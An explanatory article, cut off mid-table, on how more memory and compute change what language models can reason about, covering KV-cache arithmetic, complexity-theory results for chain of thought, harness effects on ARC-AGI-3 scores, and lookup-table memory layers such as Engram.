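# How more memory and compute change what AI models can reason about, and what this means for forecasting

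## What do memory and compute mean for an AI model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and computes how likely every possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The AI systems that now write code, prove theorems and play games mostly consist of such a model with other software around it. Most of the models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. How well these systems reason depends on their training, on how much information they can draw on while they work, usually called "memory", and on how much arithmetic they can do, usually called "compute". Both words cover several different things, and increasing one of those things does not have the same effect as increasing another.

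### One token through a transformer

*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, divides a model's work on a question into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole question, say a thousand tokens, in parallel. During generation, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each token needs its own pass through the network.

In one such pass, the newest token enters the network as a list of numbers. The network has dozens of layers, and at each layer the hardware reads that layer's weights (the numbers fixed by training, also called parameters) and multiplies the token's list by them. The products include a query, a key and a value. The key and value are a record of this token, used when processing later tokens. The layer compares the query with every earlier key, converts the match scores into proportions that add up to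 one, and blends the earlier values in those proportions. For a query q, with K and V standing for all the keys and values so far and d for the length of a key, the result is softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V. This operation, called attention, is how earlier text affects the processing of the current token.

The stored keys and values make up the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the entire text for each new token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever." Each pass reads the weights and the entire cache, and adds one key and one value per attention head at each layer, without changing the weights.

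For each token, a model performs about two operations per weight, however long the text is, plus attention arithmetic that grows with every token in the cache. With Singh's formulas and his figures for Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, the two amounts are equal at roughly 53,000 tokens. But reading memory often slows generation more than arithmetic does. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory, and generating text for a single user takes only about one operation per byte, so the processor spends most of its time waiting. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* therefore counts the time for arithmetic and for reading memory separately.

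The size of the cache in bytes is two (for a key and a value) times the number of layers, times the number of key-value heads per layer, times the length of each key, times the bytes per number, times the number of tokens. Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and keys of length 128, and uses two bytes per number. That makes 147,456 bytes, or 144 KB, for a single token, which may be four or five letters of text. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025), a study of how best to divide a fixed memory budget, reports that the whole model takes 2.49 GB with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, while the cache for one 32,000-token answer takes 4.42 GB.

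The cache for a single long answer can therefore be larger than the model's weights, but this depends on the model and on how its weights are stored. At 16 bits per weight, the same model's weights take 7.49 GB, more than its cache. Qwen3-8B has about twice as many weights but, by Raschka's calculation, the same cache per token, because it has the same number of layers and key-value heads. The newer Qwen3.6-27B keeps a full cache in only 16 of its 64 layers, and the other 48 store a state of fixed size. By the arithmetic in *Minima-KV* (2026), its cache for a text of this length is 2 GB, less than half that of a model with about a seventh as many weights. In all of these models, the cache grows in proportion to the text, and each conversation needs its own, whereas one copy of the weights can serve every user of a machine.

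### Where a model holds information, and when it spends compute

The information a model needs to solve a problem can be in three places. *AI Meets Brain*, a survey by Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), uses a similar classification.

A model's weights hold what it learned in training, such as grammar, facts and ways of doing things. They stay fixed after training ends, so they contain nothing about later events. They don't store facts as separate entries that someone could look up and correct, and a model that has learned a fact only weakly may produce a plausible falsehood.

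The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own output. The window's contents at a given moment are the model's working memory, which the hardware stores as the KV cache. Models from 2017 to 2021 had windows of 512 to 4,096 tokens, according to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026). Most of the leading models in a November 2026 ranking from Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers, list about a million tokens, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Typical use is well below these maximums, and *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that whoever runs a model may set a lower limit than the model allows. The question and any documents share the window with the model's chain of thought, the intermediate tokens it writes before its answer. Those tokens are also working memory, and theorists have proved results about how far they extend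 what a transformer can compute.

External memory is everything outside the model that can be brought back into the window, such as files, databases and notes. A model carries nothing over from one session to the next by itself. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of coding agents, which save drafts and the state of their terminal to disk so they can resume after the window resets. This storage is cheap and practically unlimited, but a note on disk has no effect on the answer until it is fetched. Liang and colleagues list delay and irrelevant passages as drawbacks of fetching. The fetching is done by the harness, the software around the model that controls what the model sees, what it keeps between steps and which tools it has. Many harnesses also use compaction, which replaces older context with a shorter summary when the window fills up.

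Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model's weights, which the developer does once. The usual estimate, which the chip company MatX takes from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, is six operations per weight per token of training text. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers a question, at two operations per weight per token plus attention. Training a hypothetical model with 4 billion weights on a trillion tokens of text takes 2.4 × 10²² operations. A 32,000-token answer from that model takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ before attention, so training takes as many operations as some ninety million such answers.

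Only some of these resources can grow after training has ended. Adding weights requires a new model, or at least more training, and the maximum context window also depends largely on design and training. But anyone can fill more of the existing window, attach external memory, or allow more inference compute. Kim and colleagues increased inference compute in two ways. When a model was about to finish, their software replaced its stop signal with the word "Wait" so that it kept reasoning, up to a budget of 30,000 tokens. They also let a model answer the same question up to 16 times and took the most frequent answer. Neither method changed the weights, so a model's performance is not fully determined when it is released.

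### What "better reasoning" can mean

Say that a model gets more memory and its score on a reasoning test goes up. Several quite different things may have happened.

With more memory or compute, a model may solve longer problems of a kind it could already solve, such as a proof of forty steps when it used to fail after ten steps of the same sort. It may make fewer errors on problems of the same length. It may reach the same results with fewer tokens, less time or less money. Or it may solve a kind of problem it couldn't solve before. Only this last change should count as a new reasoning ability, and only if the earlier system failed however many attempts it had. A model that finds the right answer once in a hundred tries already has the ability, but unreliably. Repeated attempts will help that model if someone can check the answers, but they won't help if the true success rate is zero.

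Adding long numbers looks like a simple test of this distinction. The procedure taught at school is the same for six digits and for sixty, so a longer sum should only take more steps. In the experiments of *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), models train on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and are tested on numbers of 20 to 60 digits, and an answer counts only if every digit is right. Ordinary transformers struggle with the longer sums unless they get extra hints about the position of each digit. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues from failures like this that a model with 95% accuracy has failed to learn addition, since a child who understands addition does not sometimes say that two plus two is five.

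Errors in long sums don't by themselves show that a model doesn't understand addition, since people who understand it also make slips, and slips accumulate. If a model gets each digit right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets 82% of 20-digit sums entirely right and 55% of 60-digit sums. If it gets each digit right 99.9% of the time, the figure for 60-digit sums rises to 94%. The model then solves longer problems because it makes fewer errors. In contrast, a model that has only learned a pattern tied to the lengths in its training data does well up to the trained length, but its accuracy collapses just beyond it, and more attempts don't help. If a design change then lets this model add numbers of any length, the task is still a longer version of an old problem, but the model has a general procedure it lacked before. The strict standard counts this as a new ability if sums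 beyond the trained length are a separate kind of problem, but it doesn't specify whether they are.

Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game seems to belong at the other end. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover by trial what the goal is and what each action does. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that the model scored at best 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and uses compaction.

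Part of this difference is clearly in efficiency, since the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved at the same reasoning setting. The rest is harder to classify because the score rewards players for needing few actions compared with people, so it can rise when a model completes more levels or when it wastes fewer moves on levels it was already completing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a clearer example from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

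The weights were the same, so they already contained whatever Sol needed to learn the game, and in that sense the model gained nothing. But the system of model and harness went from failure to success. Whether this meets the strict standard depends on how the old system would have done with far more attempts, which a leaderboard cannot show. Even a hundred failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. In practice, calling something "a new kind of problem" is a judgement about a particular system, and it becomes firmer with more failures under the old conditions.

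### What a forecaster can read off a score

Forecasters usually extend a series of benchmark scores. The series is meaningful only if each score was measured under comparable conditions, including the model's memory, budget and harness. After Astra's release in September 2026, people compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a TNW article that also corrects the outlet's own earlier coverage, explains that the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. This 55-point gain is still very large for one new model, but smaller than the 92-point difference in the original comparison.

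The reasoning budget matters about as much as the harness. With the Standard harness, ARC Prize measured 35.2% for Astra with reasoning off, 17.5% at the low setting, and 62.7% at the maximum, so the score doesn't rise steadily with the budget. A higher score can also cost less. The 99.9% run, which used a different harness, cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run cost about $26,000. If a forecasting question from early 2026 was whether any model would pass 90% on this benchmark by the end of September, and it didn't specify the harness, it would resolve yes with one harness and no with the other.

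## What can a model compute in principle when it gets more working memory?

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time and memory solving them requires. To apply it to language models, theorists treat a transformer as a machine that reads a string of n tokens and answers yes or no, and ask which problems it could solve at every length n with the best possible weights. Their results describe how the steps and memory needed grow with n. They don't show whether training would find those weights.

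### Answering at once

A transformer that answers immediately makes one pass through a fixed number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of this field, compares such a pass to a circuit, a network of simple gates that each compute "not", "and", "or" or "majority" of their inputs. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if circuits can solve it in a fixed number of stages, whatever the input length n, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. A transformer layer fits this description because attention handles all positions in parallel, and averaging over them takes majority gates. If the numbers inside the model have about log n bits each, every problem it can decide in one pass is in TC0.

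Wide, shallow circuits are good at work that splits into independent parts, such as counting how often a word occurs, but they seem to be bad at work in which each step needs the result of the last. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the input lists a thousand swaps. The obvious method follows the ball through a thousand steps in a row, and nobody knows how to find it in a fixed number of parallel stages. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives the general form of this task, which is simulating an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. Its other examples of tasks that seem hard for these circuits are deciding whether a route exists through a map of one-way streets and solving linear equations.

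No one has proved that these problems lie outside TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of n, though few theorists believe it. We can also conclude little about short inputs from the limit, since a model with enough layers can follow a few swaps in one pass. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, cite a proof that the number of layers needed for automata and the route problem grows only with the logarithm of n, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of layers. Unlike adding tokens, though, adding layers requires a new model.

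### Writing down intermediate steps

Chain of thought helps because every token the model writes becomes part of its input. A result from the last layer re-enters at the first layer, so a computation can have many more dependent steps than the model has layers. In the cup example, the model can write the ball's position after each swap, so each new position depends only on the previous position and the next swap.

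The gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input. The table gives the main cases, ignoring constant factors.

| Steps written | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What they make possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | No known problem beyond those |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Everything an automaton can do, such as following the cups |
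| Quadratic | About 1,000,000 | Deciding whether a route exists along one-way streets |
| Any polynomial | 1,000 to some fixed power | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, a class called P |

Theoretical estimates of how much a logarithmic number of steps helps a transformer have fallen. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer taking that many steps can compute no more than a computer with a logarithmic amount of memory. That limit might be slightly higher than TC0, but they found no concrete problem that such short chains help with. Kolaitis and Sengupta lowered the limit to TC0 itself, the same class as with no steps.

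The proofs for longer chains use the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines what to write, which way to move and which state to enter. Its running time is the number of steps it takes, and its space is the number of cells it uses. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens, each recording one step.

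Simulating the machine is difficult because the transformer has no tape, only this record of past steps. To work out what the current cell contains, it adds up all the earlier head movements to get the head's position. It then finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position and looks up the symbol written there. Attention can do both, at least in the idealised form the proof assumes, where it gives equal weight to the best matches and none to anything else. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens, taking roughly t² + n² steps. The squares arise because each token attends to all the tokens before it.

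*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that there is no point beyond which extra steps stop helping, a question the results above leave open. For any reasonable budget of r(n) steps that is at least linear, and any positive number ε, some problem can be solved by a transformer with r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not by any transformer with r(n) steps. For example, transformers can solve strictly more problems with n^1.01 steps than with n steps. Unlike the limits of TC0, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

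The proof starts from the simulations between transformers and Turing machines. Converting from one to the other and back adds steps, so the simulations alone only show that a transformer can compute more with r(n)⁹ steps than with r(n). To narrow this gap, Le and colleagues assume that a smaller increase adds nothing, then pad the input with filler symbols. Because the step budget depends on the input's length, padding turns the assumption into the same claim about a larger increase. Repeating this eventually implies that r(n)⁹ steps add nothing over r(n), which contradicts the result from the simulations. Because the proof is by contradiction, it doesn't identify a useful problem that needs the extra steps. It also doesn't cover chains shorter than the input.

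### Steps and memory are different limits

In Merrill and Sabharwal's model, every step stays in the context window, so the window has to grow as fast as the chain of thought. Li and Wang instead let old tokens drop out. Their transformer has a fixed number of weights with a fixed number of bits each, and it may write as many tokens as it needs, but each new token depends only on the last s(n) tokens. They call the class of problems that it can solve WINDOW[s(n)], and compare it with SPACE[s(n)], the problems a Turing machine can solve with s(n) cells, up to a constant factor in both cases. For any window at least as long as the input, they prove that

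WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)].

The length of the window therefore has to match the memory that a problem needs, however many steps the solution takes.

The transformer can compute no more than the Turing machine, because the Turing machine can simulate it. The Turing machine keeps the latest s(n) tokens on its tape, computes the next token by carrying out the transformer's arithmetic, appends that token, deletes the oldest one and clears its working area. This uses at most a fixed multiple of s(n) tape cells.

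For the other direction, Li and Wang use a Post machine, an automaton with a queue. At each step it removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. A queue can hold a Turing machine's tape in a circle, and rotating it brings any cell to the front. The context window serves as the queue, and each token stores one tape symbol together with the machine's current state. Attention fetches the symbol from the oldest token in the window and the state from the newest. The next part of the layer looks up the rule for that pair, and the model writes the result as a new token while the oldest one slides out. One layer with one attention head is enough. For longer inputs, only the position signals have to change, according to an explicit formula.

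This construction is slow because the Turing machine can step back to a neighbouring cell in one move, while the transformer may have to cycle through the whole queue to reach the same cell. If the original computation takes t(n) steps, the transformer writes on the order of t(n)·s(n) tokens. Li and Wang leave open whether t(n) tokens would be enough.

A 20-digit binary counter needs little memory but many steps. To count from 0 to 1,048,575, a machine needs only 20 cells, because it overwrites them, but it has to go through about a million values. With the queue method, a transformer adds one by rewriting all 20 digits, starting with the lowest and carrying where necessary. It writes about 21 million tokens but never looks back more than about 20 tokens. If it had to keep everything, even one token per value would fill a window of a million tokens, the most that many leading models offer.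 On Qwen3-4B, whose cache takes 144 KB per token, 20 tokens would take about 3 MB, a million about 155 GB, and all 21 million about 3 TB. Dropping old tokens lets the computation fit in memory but doesn't reduce the number of steps. A 40-digit counter needs only twice as many cells as a 20-digit one, but about a million times as many steps.

Exhaustive search has the same structure as counting. To try every combination of 20 yes-or-no choices, a solver only has to remember the problem and its current place in the search. With a window that grows as some power of n and unlimited steps, a transformer can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only polynomial memory. PSPACE contains all of P, and Li and Wang cite the puzzle game Sokoban as one of the hardest problems in the class. Most theorists believe these hardest problems can take far more than polynomial time, though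 no one has proved it.

### Deleting finished work

A trained model may still need its oldest tokens, so it can't simply discard them. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to mark which parts of their work could be deleted. The model writes one marker when it starts a subtask, another between its working and its answer, and a third when the subtask is finished. At the third marker, the software deletes the working and keeps the answer. Subtasks can contain further subtasks, just as a function in a program can call other functions.

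One test was to evaluate logical formulas that contain "for all" and "there exists", which is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. For formulas with ten variables, deletion cut the longest sequence the model had to hold from 151,661 tokens to 649. Another test was a version of Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which of five houses and who owns the fish. A model with 25 million weights and a window of 2,048 tokens got 97% of these puzzles right with deletion. The same design with an ordinary chain of thought got 25%, which is close to guessing. Both methods reached 99% on puzzles with only three houses, so the difference appeared when the working no longer fitted in the window.

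Yang and colleagues trained the models on worked solutions generated by a conventional algorithm, with the markers already in place, so the models didn't discover the method or the markers on their own. The experiment therefore shows how much a shortage of memory can limit a model's use of a method it has been taught. Under the strict standard for a new ability, the five-house puzzle counts only as a larger version of one that the ordinary model could already solve.

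Yang and colleagues also prove that a transformer with deletion can do the work of any Turing machine that uses T steps and S cells, with a number of tokens proportional to T and a window proportional to S. The transformer avoids the extra factor in Li and Wang's construction by compressing its text only when the text is more than twice as long as what it would keep. Each compression then takes no more than a fixed multiple of the work done since the last one. Li and Wang object that the number of bits in this transformer still has to increase with the length of the input.

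*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proves that every computation on a Turing machine with several tapes, not only the counter, can be done with much less memory than the number of steps it takes. If the machine takes t steps, another can get the same result using memory proportional to √(t log t). The best earlier bound, from 1975, was proportional to t/log t. For a million steps, ignoring constant factors, the new result lowers the bound from about 50,000 cells to about 4,500.

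His method cuts the computation into blocks of b steps. Each block's result depends on the results of a few earlier blocks, so the dependencies form a tree about t/b levels high. Evaluating the tree the obvious way stores about b bits for each level, which comes to t bits and saves no memory. Williams uses an algorithm by Cook and Mertz that shares storage between the levels and needs only about b + (t/b) log b bits. The two terms are equal when b is about √(t log t).

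Together with Li and Wang's theorem, this means that a transformer could carry out any such computation in a window of roughly √(t log t) tokens, as long as the input fits. But the method saves memory by recomputing the same blocks over and over, which takes far more time. Williams also doesn't know how to extend it to computers that can jump to any memory address, as real ones do. Williams's theorem still implies that some problems that need only n cells take nearly n² steps on these machines, however much extra memory is available.

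### A fixed model and its harness

A system is Turing-complete if it can compute anything that a computer can compute, on inputs of any length. Many papers have claimed that transformers are Turing-complete. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of the proofs use a different transformer for each input length, because the window or the precision of the numbers increases with the input. A released model has a fixed window and fixed precision. Cui and colleagues compare the proofs to results about circuits, where each input length needs its own circuit and nobody would call any one circuit universal.

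Cui and colleagues put both Merrill and Sabharwal's construction and Li and Wang's on the list of growing families. The case against Li and Wang is weaker than the case against most others on the list, because their construction keeps the same weights and they say openly that its window must grow. Cui and colleagues accept such theorems as statements about the resources a problem needs. They dispute what the theorems imply for a released model when its input is longer than its window.

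In that situation the harness controls the model's input, and Cui and colleagues show that how it does so changes what the whole system can compute. Suppose the harness summarizes the context each time the window fills up (compaction), then continues reading the input. The system then retains only one window's worth of tokens at any moment, and only a fixed number of different windows are possible. However good the summaries are, the system is an automaton with constant memory, so it can't decide, for strings of every length, whether two strings are identical or whether a binary sum is correct.

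A constant amount of memory can still be very large. A window of a million tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold about 16.6 million bits, or 2 MB. That is enough for a 20-digit counter and for most tasks with few important facts. The limit matters when a task requires the system to hold more detail than this at once, such as comparing two random texts of ten million tokens each after reading each once. In practice, a summary of ordinary prose will also lose details long before it reaches the theoretical maximum.

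Other harnesses give the same model more memory to work with. In one scheme, the harness stores text that doesn't fit in the window in a queue, and the model repeatedly reads from the front and writes to the back. This gives the system memory proportional to the length of the input, and Cui and colleagues show that a two-token window is enough. If the model may write two tokens for every one it removes, the queue can grow without limit and the system becomes Turing-complete. The system is also Turing-complete if the model can read and write an external memory. The coding agents that save drafts to disk as well as summarising are closer to the external-memory case, so the constant-memory result doesn't apply to them.

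But a powerful system can contain a weak model. Cui and colleagues point out that a harness that can run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever the model does, so their results cover only harnesses limited to simple operations, such as moving tokens in and out of a queue.

### Representing a method and learning it

These theorems all concern weights that someone could choose by hand. Training may not find them, even when the task is small and the model is large enough. In a study described by the UChicago Data Science Institute, Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and colleagues trained transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. With standard training, models with 2 to 12 layers all got less than 1% of the products right.

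The researchers compared the models that failed with one trained by a method called implicit chain of thought. Early in this training, the examples include written-out intermediate steps, which are gradually removed until the model has to produce the answer without them. The model trained this way got 100% right. Its early layers computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at particular positions, and its later layers retrieved the products needed for each digit of the answer. The researchers could read running sums from its internal state, but not from those of the models with standard training.

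They then went back to the failing two-layer model and added a second training goal, predicting the running sum at each step. Accuracy rose to 99%, whereas adding ten more layers hadn't helped. Two layers could therefore represent a method that worked almost every time, but standard training had settled on a worse solution. This counts against the explanation in the institute's summary, which partly attributes the original failure to an architecture that gave the model no way to store and retrieve intermediate results.

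Learning can also fail in a way that only shows up when the memory gets larger. He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, report that a transformer trained to reverse strings of up to 40 symbols did so without error, but was no better than chance at length 50. They attribute this to the kind of information the learned rule uses. The training data can't determine what a rule that refers to "position 41" should do there, because that position never occurred in training, whereas a rule that depends only on whether two things match involves the same few cases at every length.

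He and Wu built a memory around rules of the second kind, using counters that run in cycles. The part of the system that learns can't see a counter's value, only what it recorded the last time the counter had that value. After training on strings of at most five symbols, and with larger cycles added afterwards, the system reversed a string of a million symbols without error. However, He and Wu designed the memory by hand, and the system learned only the rule for using it. Li and Wang's transformer is also designed so that its rule stays the same when its window grows. An ordinary model may have learned a rule that doesn't carry over to a longer window.

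### Does universality leave only speed and memory?

The physicist David Deutsch draws a much stronger conclusion from universality in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that human minds are already universal, so an artificial mind could think faster or remember more than we do, but it could not have ideas that are beyond us in principle. If he is right, extra memory might bring an AI up to the human level of understanding, but there would be no higher level to reach.

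His argument begins with Turing's proof that a single machine, the universal computer, can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. This part of the argument is secure, and Li and Wang extended it to transformers. They proved that one transformer of fixed size can compute anything computable if its context window is long enough and its prompt contains a description of the right program.

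Deutsch then adds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. He proposed this as a principle of physics in 1985. Many physicists and philosophers of mind accept it, but it is a claim about nature and could be false. If it is true, every mind is equivalent to some program.

The most disputed premise is that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind could understand. This doesn't follow from the universality of computers. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program by following its rules, and can get the right answer without understanding the problem. Deutsch recognises the difference, since he holds that today's computers are universal but can't create explanations. He supports the premise by pointing to the range of what people have explained, from atoms to stars, but that record can't include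 explanations people are unable to find.

If all the premises are true, two universal minds can differ only in how fast they think and how much they can hold, and tools can increase both. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does everything a human mind can do but much faster, from a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He illustrates differences in quality by comparing people with other animals. A chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would presumably still not discover calculus. Deutsch could agree, because he thinks chimpanzees' minds are not universal. He and Bostrom disagree about whether any possible mind could surpass people in a comparable way.

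This disagreement matters less when time is limited. Suppose a problem involves 100 yes-or-no choices, and the only known method is to try every combination. That takes very little memory, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, so a machine that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. A mind that found a shortcut might finish in an afternoon. Both are universal, and the important difference between them is their method rather than their speed or memory in the ordinary sense.

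Deutsch reasonably replies that the slower mind could learn the shortcut once someone explained it, since understanding a method is often much easier than discovering it. But someone has to discover it first, and universality doesn't guarantee that a mind will do so in any useful amount of time. Li and Wang mention Levin search, a procedure that solves any search problem as fast as the best possible algorithm, up to a constant factor. They take this as a sign that one fixed transformer could in principle reason generally. But Levin search runs all programs side by side, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its share of the time, so if the best program is 1,000 bits long, the constant factor is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

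The same problem affects the strict standard for a new reasoning ability, under which an ability is new only if the earlier system would have failed however many attempts it had. With unlimited attempts and memory, almost any system that can run programs would eventually solve every solvable problem, so no later improvement would count as new. The standard is useful only with a limit on steps, memory and attempts. Within such a limit, using the same context window better can turn near-chance results into reliable success, as deleting finished work did with the five-house puzzles.

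## Does storing more knowledge improve reasoning or only recall?

The theorems about chain of thought concern working memory. Knowledge from training is stored elsewhere, in the model's weights, in a lookup table built into it, or in a second model attached to it. More of this storage should help with recall, but its effect on reasoning is harder to measure because many questions require both. For example, to name the river that runs through the capital of the country where a composer was born, a model needs three facts and has to chain them together. If one fact is missing, the answer is wrong, and the benchmark score falls just as it would if the model had failed to reason. More stored knowledge can therefore raise the score even if the model chains facts no better than before.

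### How much size do facts need?

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. For 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, the choice might be between a model with 200 million weights trained on 5 billion tokens and one with 100 million weights trained on 10 billion. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) looked for the best split for different skills, using models of 40 million to 8 billion weights at nine compute budgets. Compared with the split that best predicts general text, the best split for factual questions had more weights, while the best split for code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning, had more text.

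The training text was 58% factual and only 20% code, which might have caused the difference, so Roberts and colleagues varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85%, and the share of code from 11% to more than 80%, at the smallest budget. A larger share of either kind increased the best model size for that skill, but at equal shares facts still needed more weights than code. They suggest that facts are harder to compress. For example, the capital of Peru can't be worked out from the capital of Chile, whereas one rule about loops applies to millions of programs. Mixture of Experts models, in which each token uses only some of the weights, seem to show a similar pattern, since *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) concludes that adding experts improves memorization more than reasoning.

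These results show which skill gains relatively more from size, but code still gained from it. Roberts and colleagues also measured the probability the models assigned to the right answer, not whether the models could write a working program. Their largest compute budget was 3 × 10²¹ operations, an eighth of what it would take to train the hypothetical 4-billion-weight model described earlier.

### How a lookup adds weights but little arithmetic

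An ordinary transformer uses every weight to process every token, so a model that stores more also has to compute more. A lookup layer instead reads only a few entries of a large table. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced an efficient version, and *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta, 2024) enlarged it to 128 billion weights.

The table contains pairs of keys and values. The layer uses them as attention does, but they are weights fixed by training rather than records of earlier text. For each token, the layer blends only the values of the few keys that best match the query.

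The layer saves arithmetic by splitting the query in half and comparing each half with its own list of 1,024 half-keys, rather than comparing the whole query with each of a million keys. Any half-key from the first list, joined to any from the second, makes a full key, so the two lists define 1,048,576 keys. A full key's score is the sum of its two halves' scores, so the best full keys can only come from the best halves. The layer therefore scores 2,048 half-keys, keeps the best few from each list and checks only their combinations. A table with 64 times as many entries needs only eight times as many half-keys.

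Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, remove the search. Their module, Engram, comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, and uses the text itself to determine which rows of memory to read. It first merges variants of a token, such as those with and without a capital letter. It then runs the last two tokens, and separately the last three, through eight hash functions, which are fixed formulas that each convert the tokens into a row number in a separate table. Two phrases may share a row in one table, but they are unlikely to do so in all eight.

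The rows, joined into one vector e, are the same wherever a phrase occurs, even if its meaning differs. Engram therefore computes a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the entry fits the context. With h for the token's current list of numbers, d for its length and W for a learned matrix, the gate is

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(We) / √d),

where norm rescales a vector and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The layer multiplies a second transformation of e by α, passes the result through a small filter over neighbouring tokens and adds it to h.

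The row numbers depend only on the text, so software can fetch the rows before the layer needs them. The table can therefore sit in the computer's ordinary memory instead of the scarcer memory on the chip. In Cheng and colleagues' test, attaching a table of 100 billion weights to a model with 8 billion weights slowed the model by 2.8%.

### What larger tables improve

Berges and colleagues attached tables of increasing size to a model with 1.3 billion weights. With 64 million entries, the model's score on TriviaQA, a test of recall, rose from 32.6 to 62.1, close to the 64.0 of Llama 2 7B, which took ten times as much compute to train. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different articles, the score rose from 13.9 to 20.5, while Llama 2 7B got 25.0. The table closed 94% of the gap to the larger model on TriviaQA and 59% on HotpotQA. The last fourfold increase in the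 table's size added 3.5 points on TriviaQA but nothing on HotpotQA. These results suggest that larger tables improve recall more than the ability to combine facts, though how much more depends on the test, since the table closed 75% of the gap on Natural Questions, which also tests recall.

They also trained a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens, with and without an added table of 64 billion weights. The table added 4.5 points on TriviaQA and 3.4 on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, but only 0.8 on HotpotQA. On the two coding tests, the HumanEval score rose by 1.8 points, which is three of its 164 problems, and the MBPP score fell by 2.0.

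Engram's results look quite different. Cheng and colleagues started from a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks (experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. The model had 26.7 billion weights and used 3.8 billion per token. For a second model, they removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer and used the freed 5.7 billion weights for a table. A third model had a table of 18.5 billion weights. All three used the same compute per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens of text.

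| Test | Experts only | 5.7B table | 18.5B table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Facts about many obscure subjects (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
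| Short programs (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

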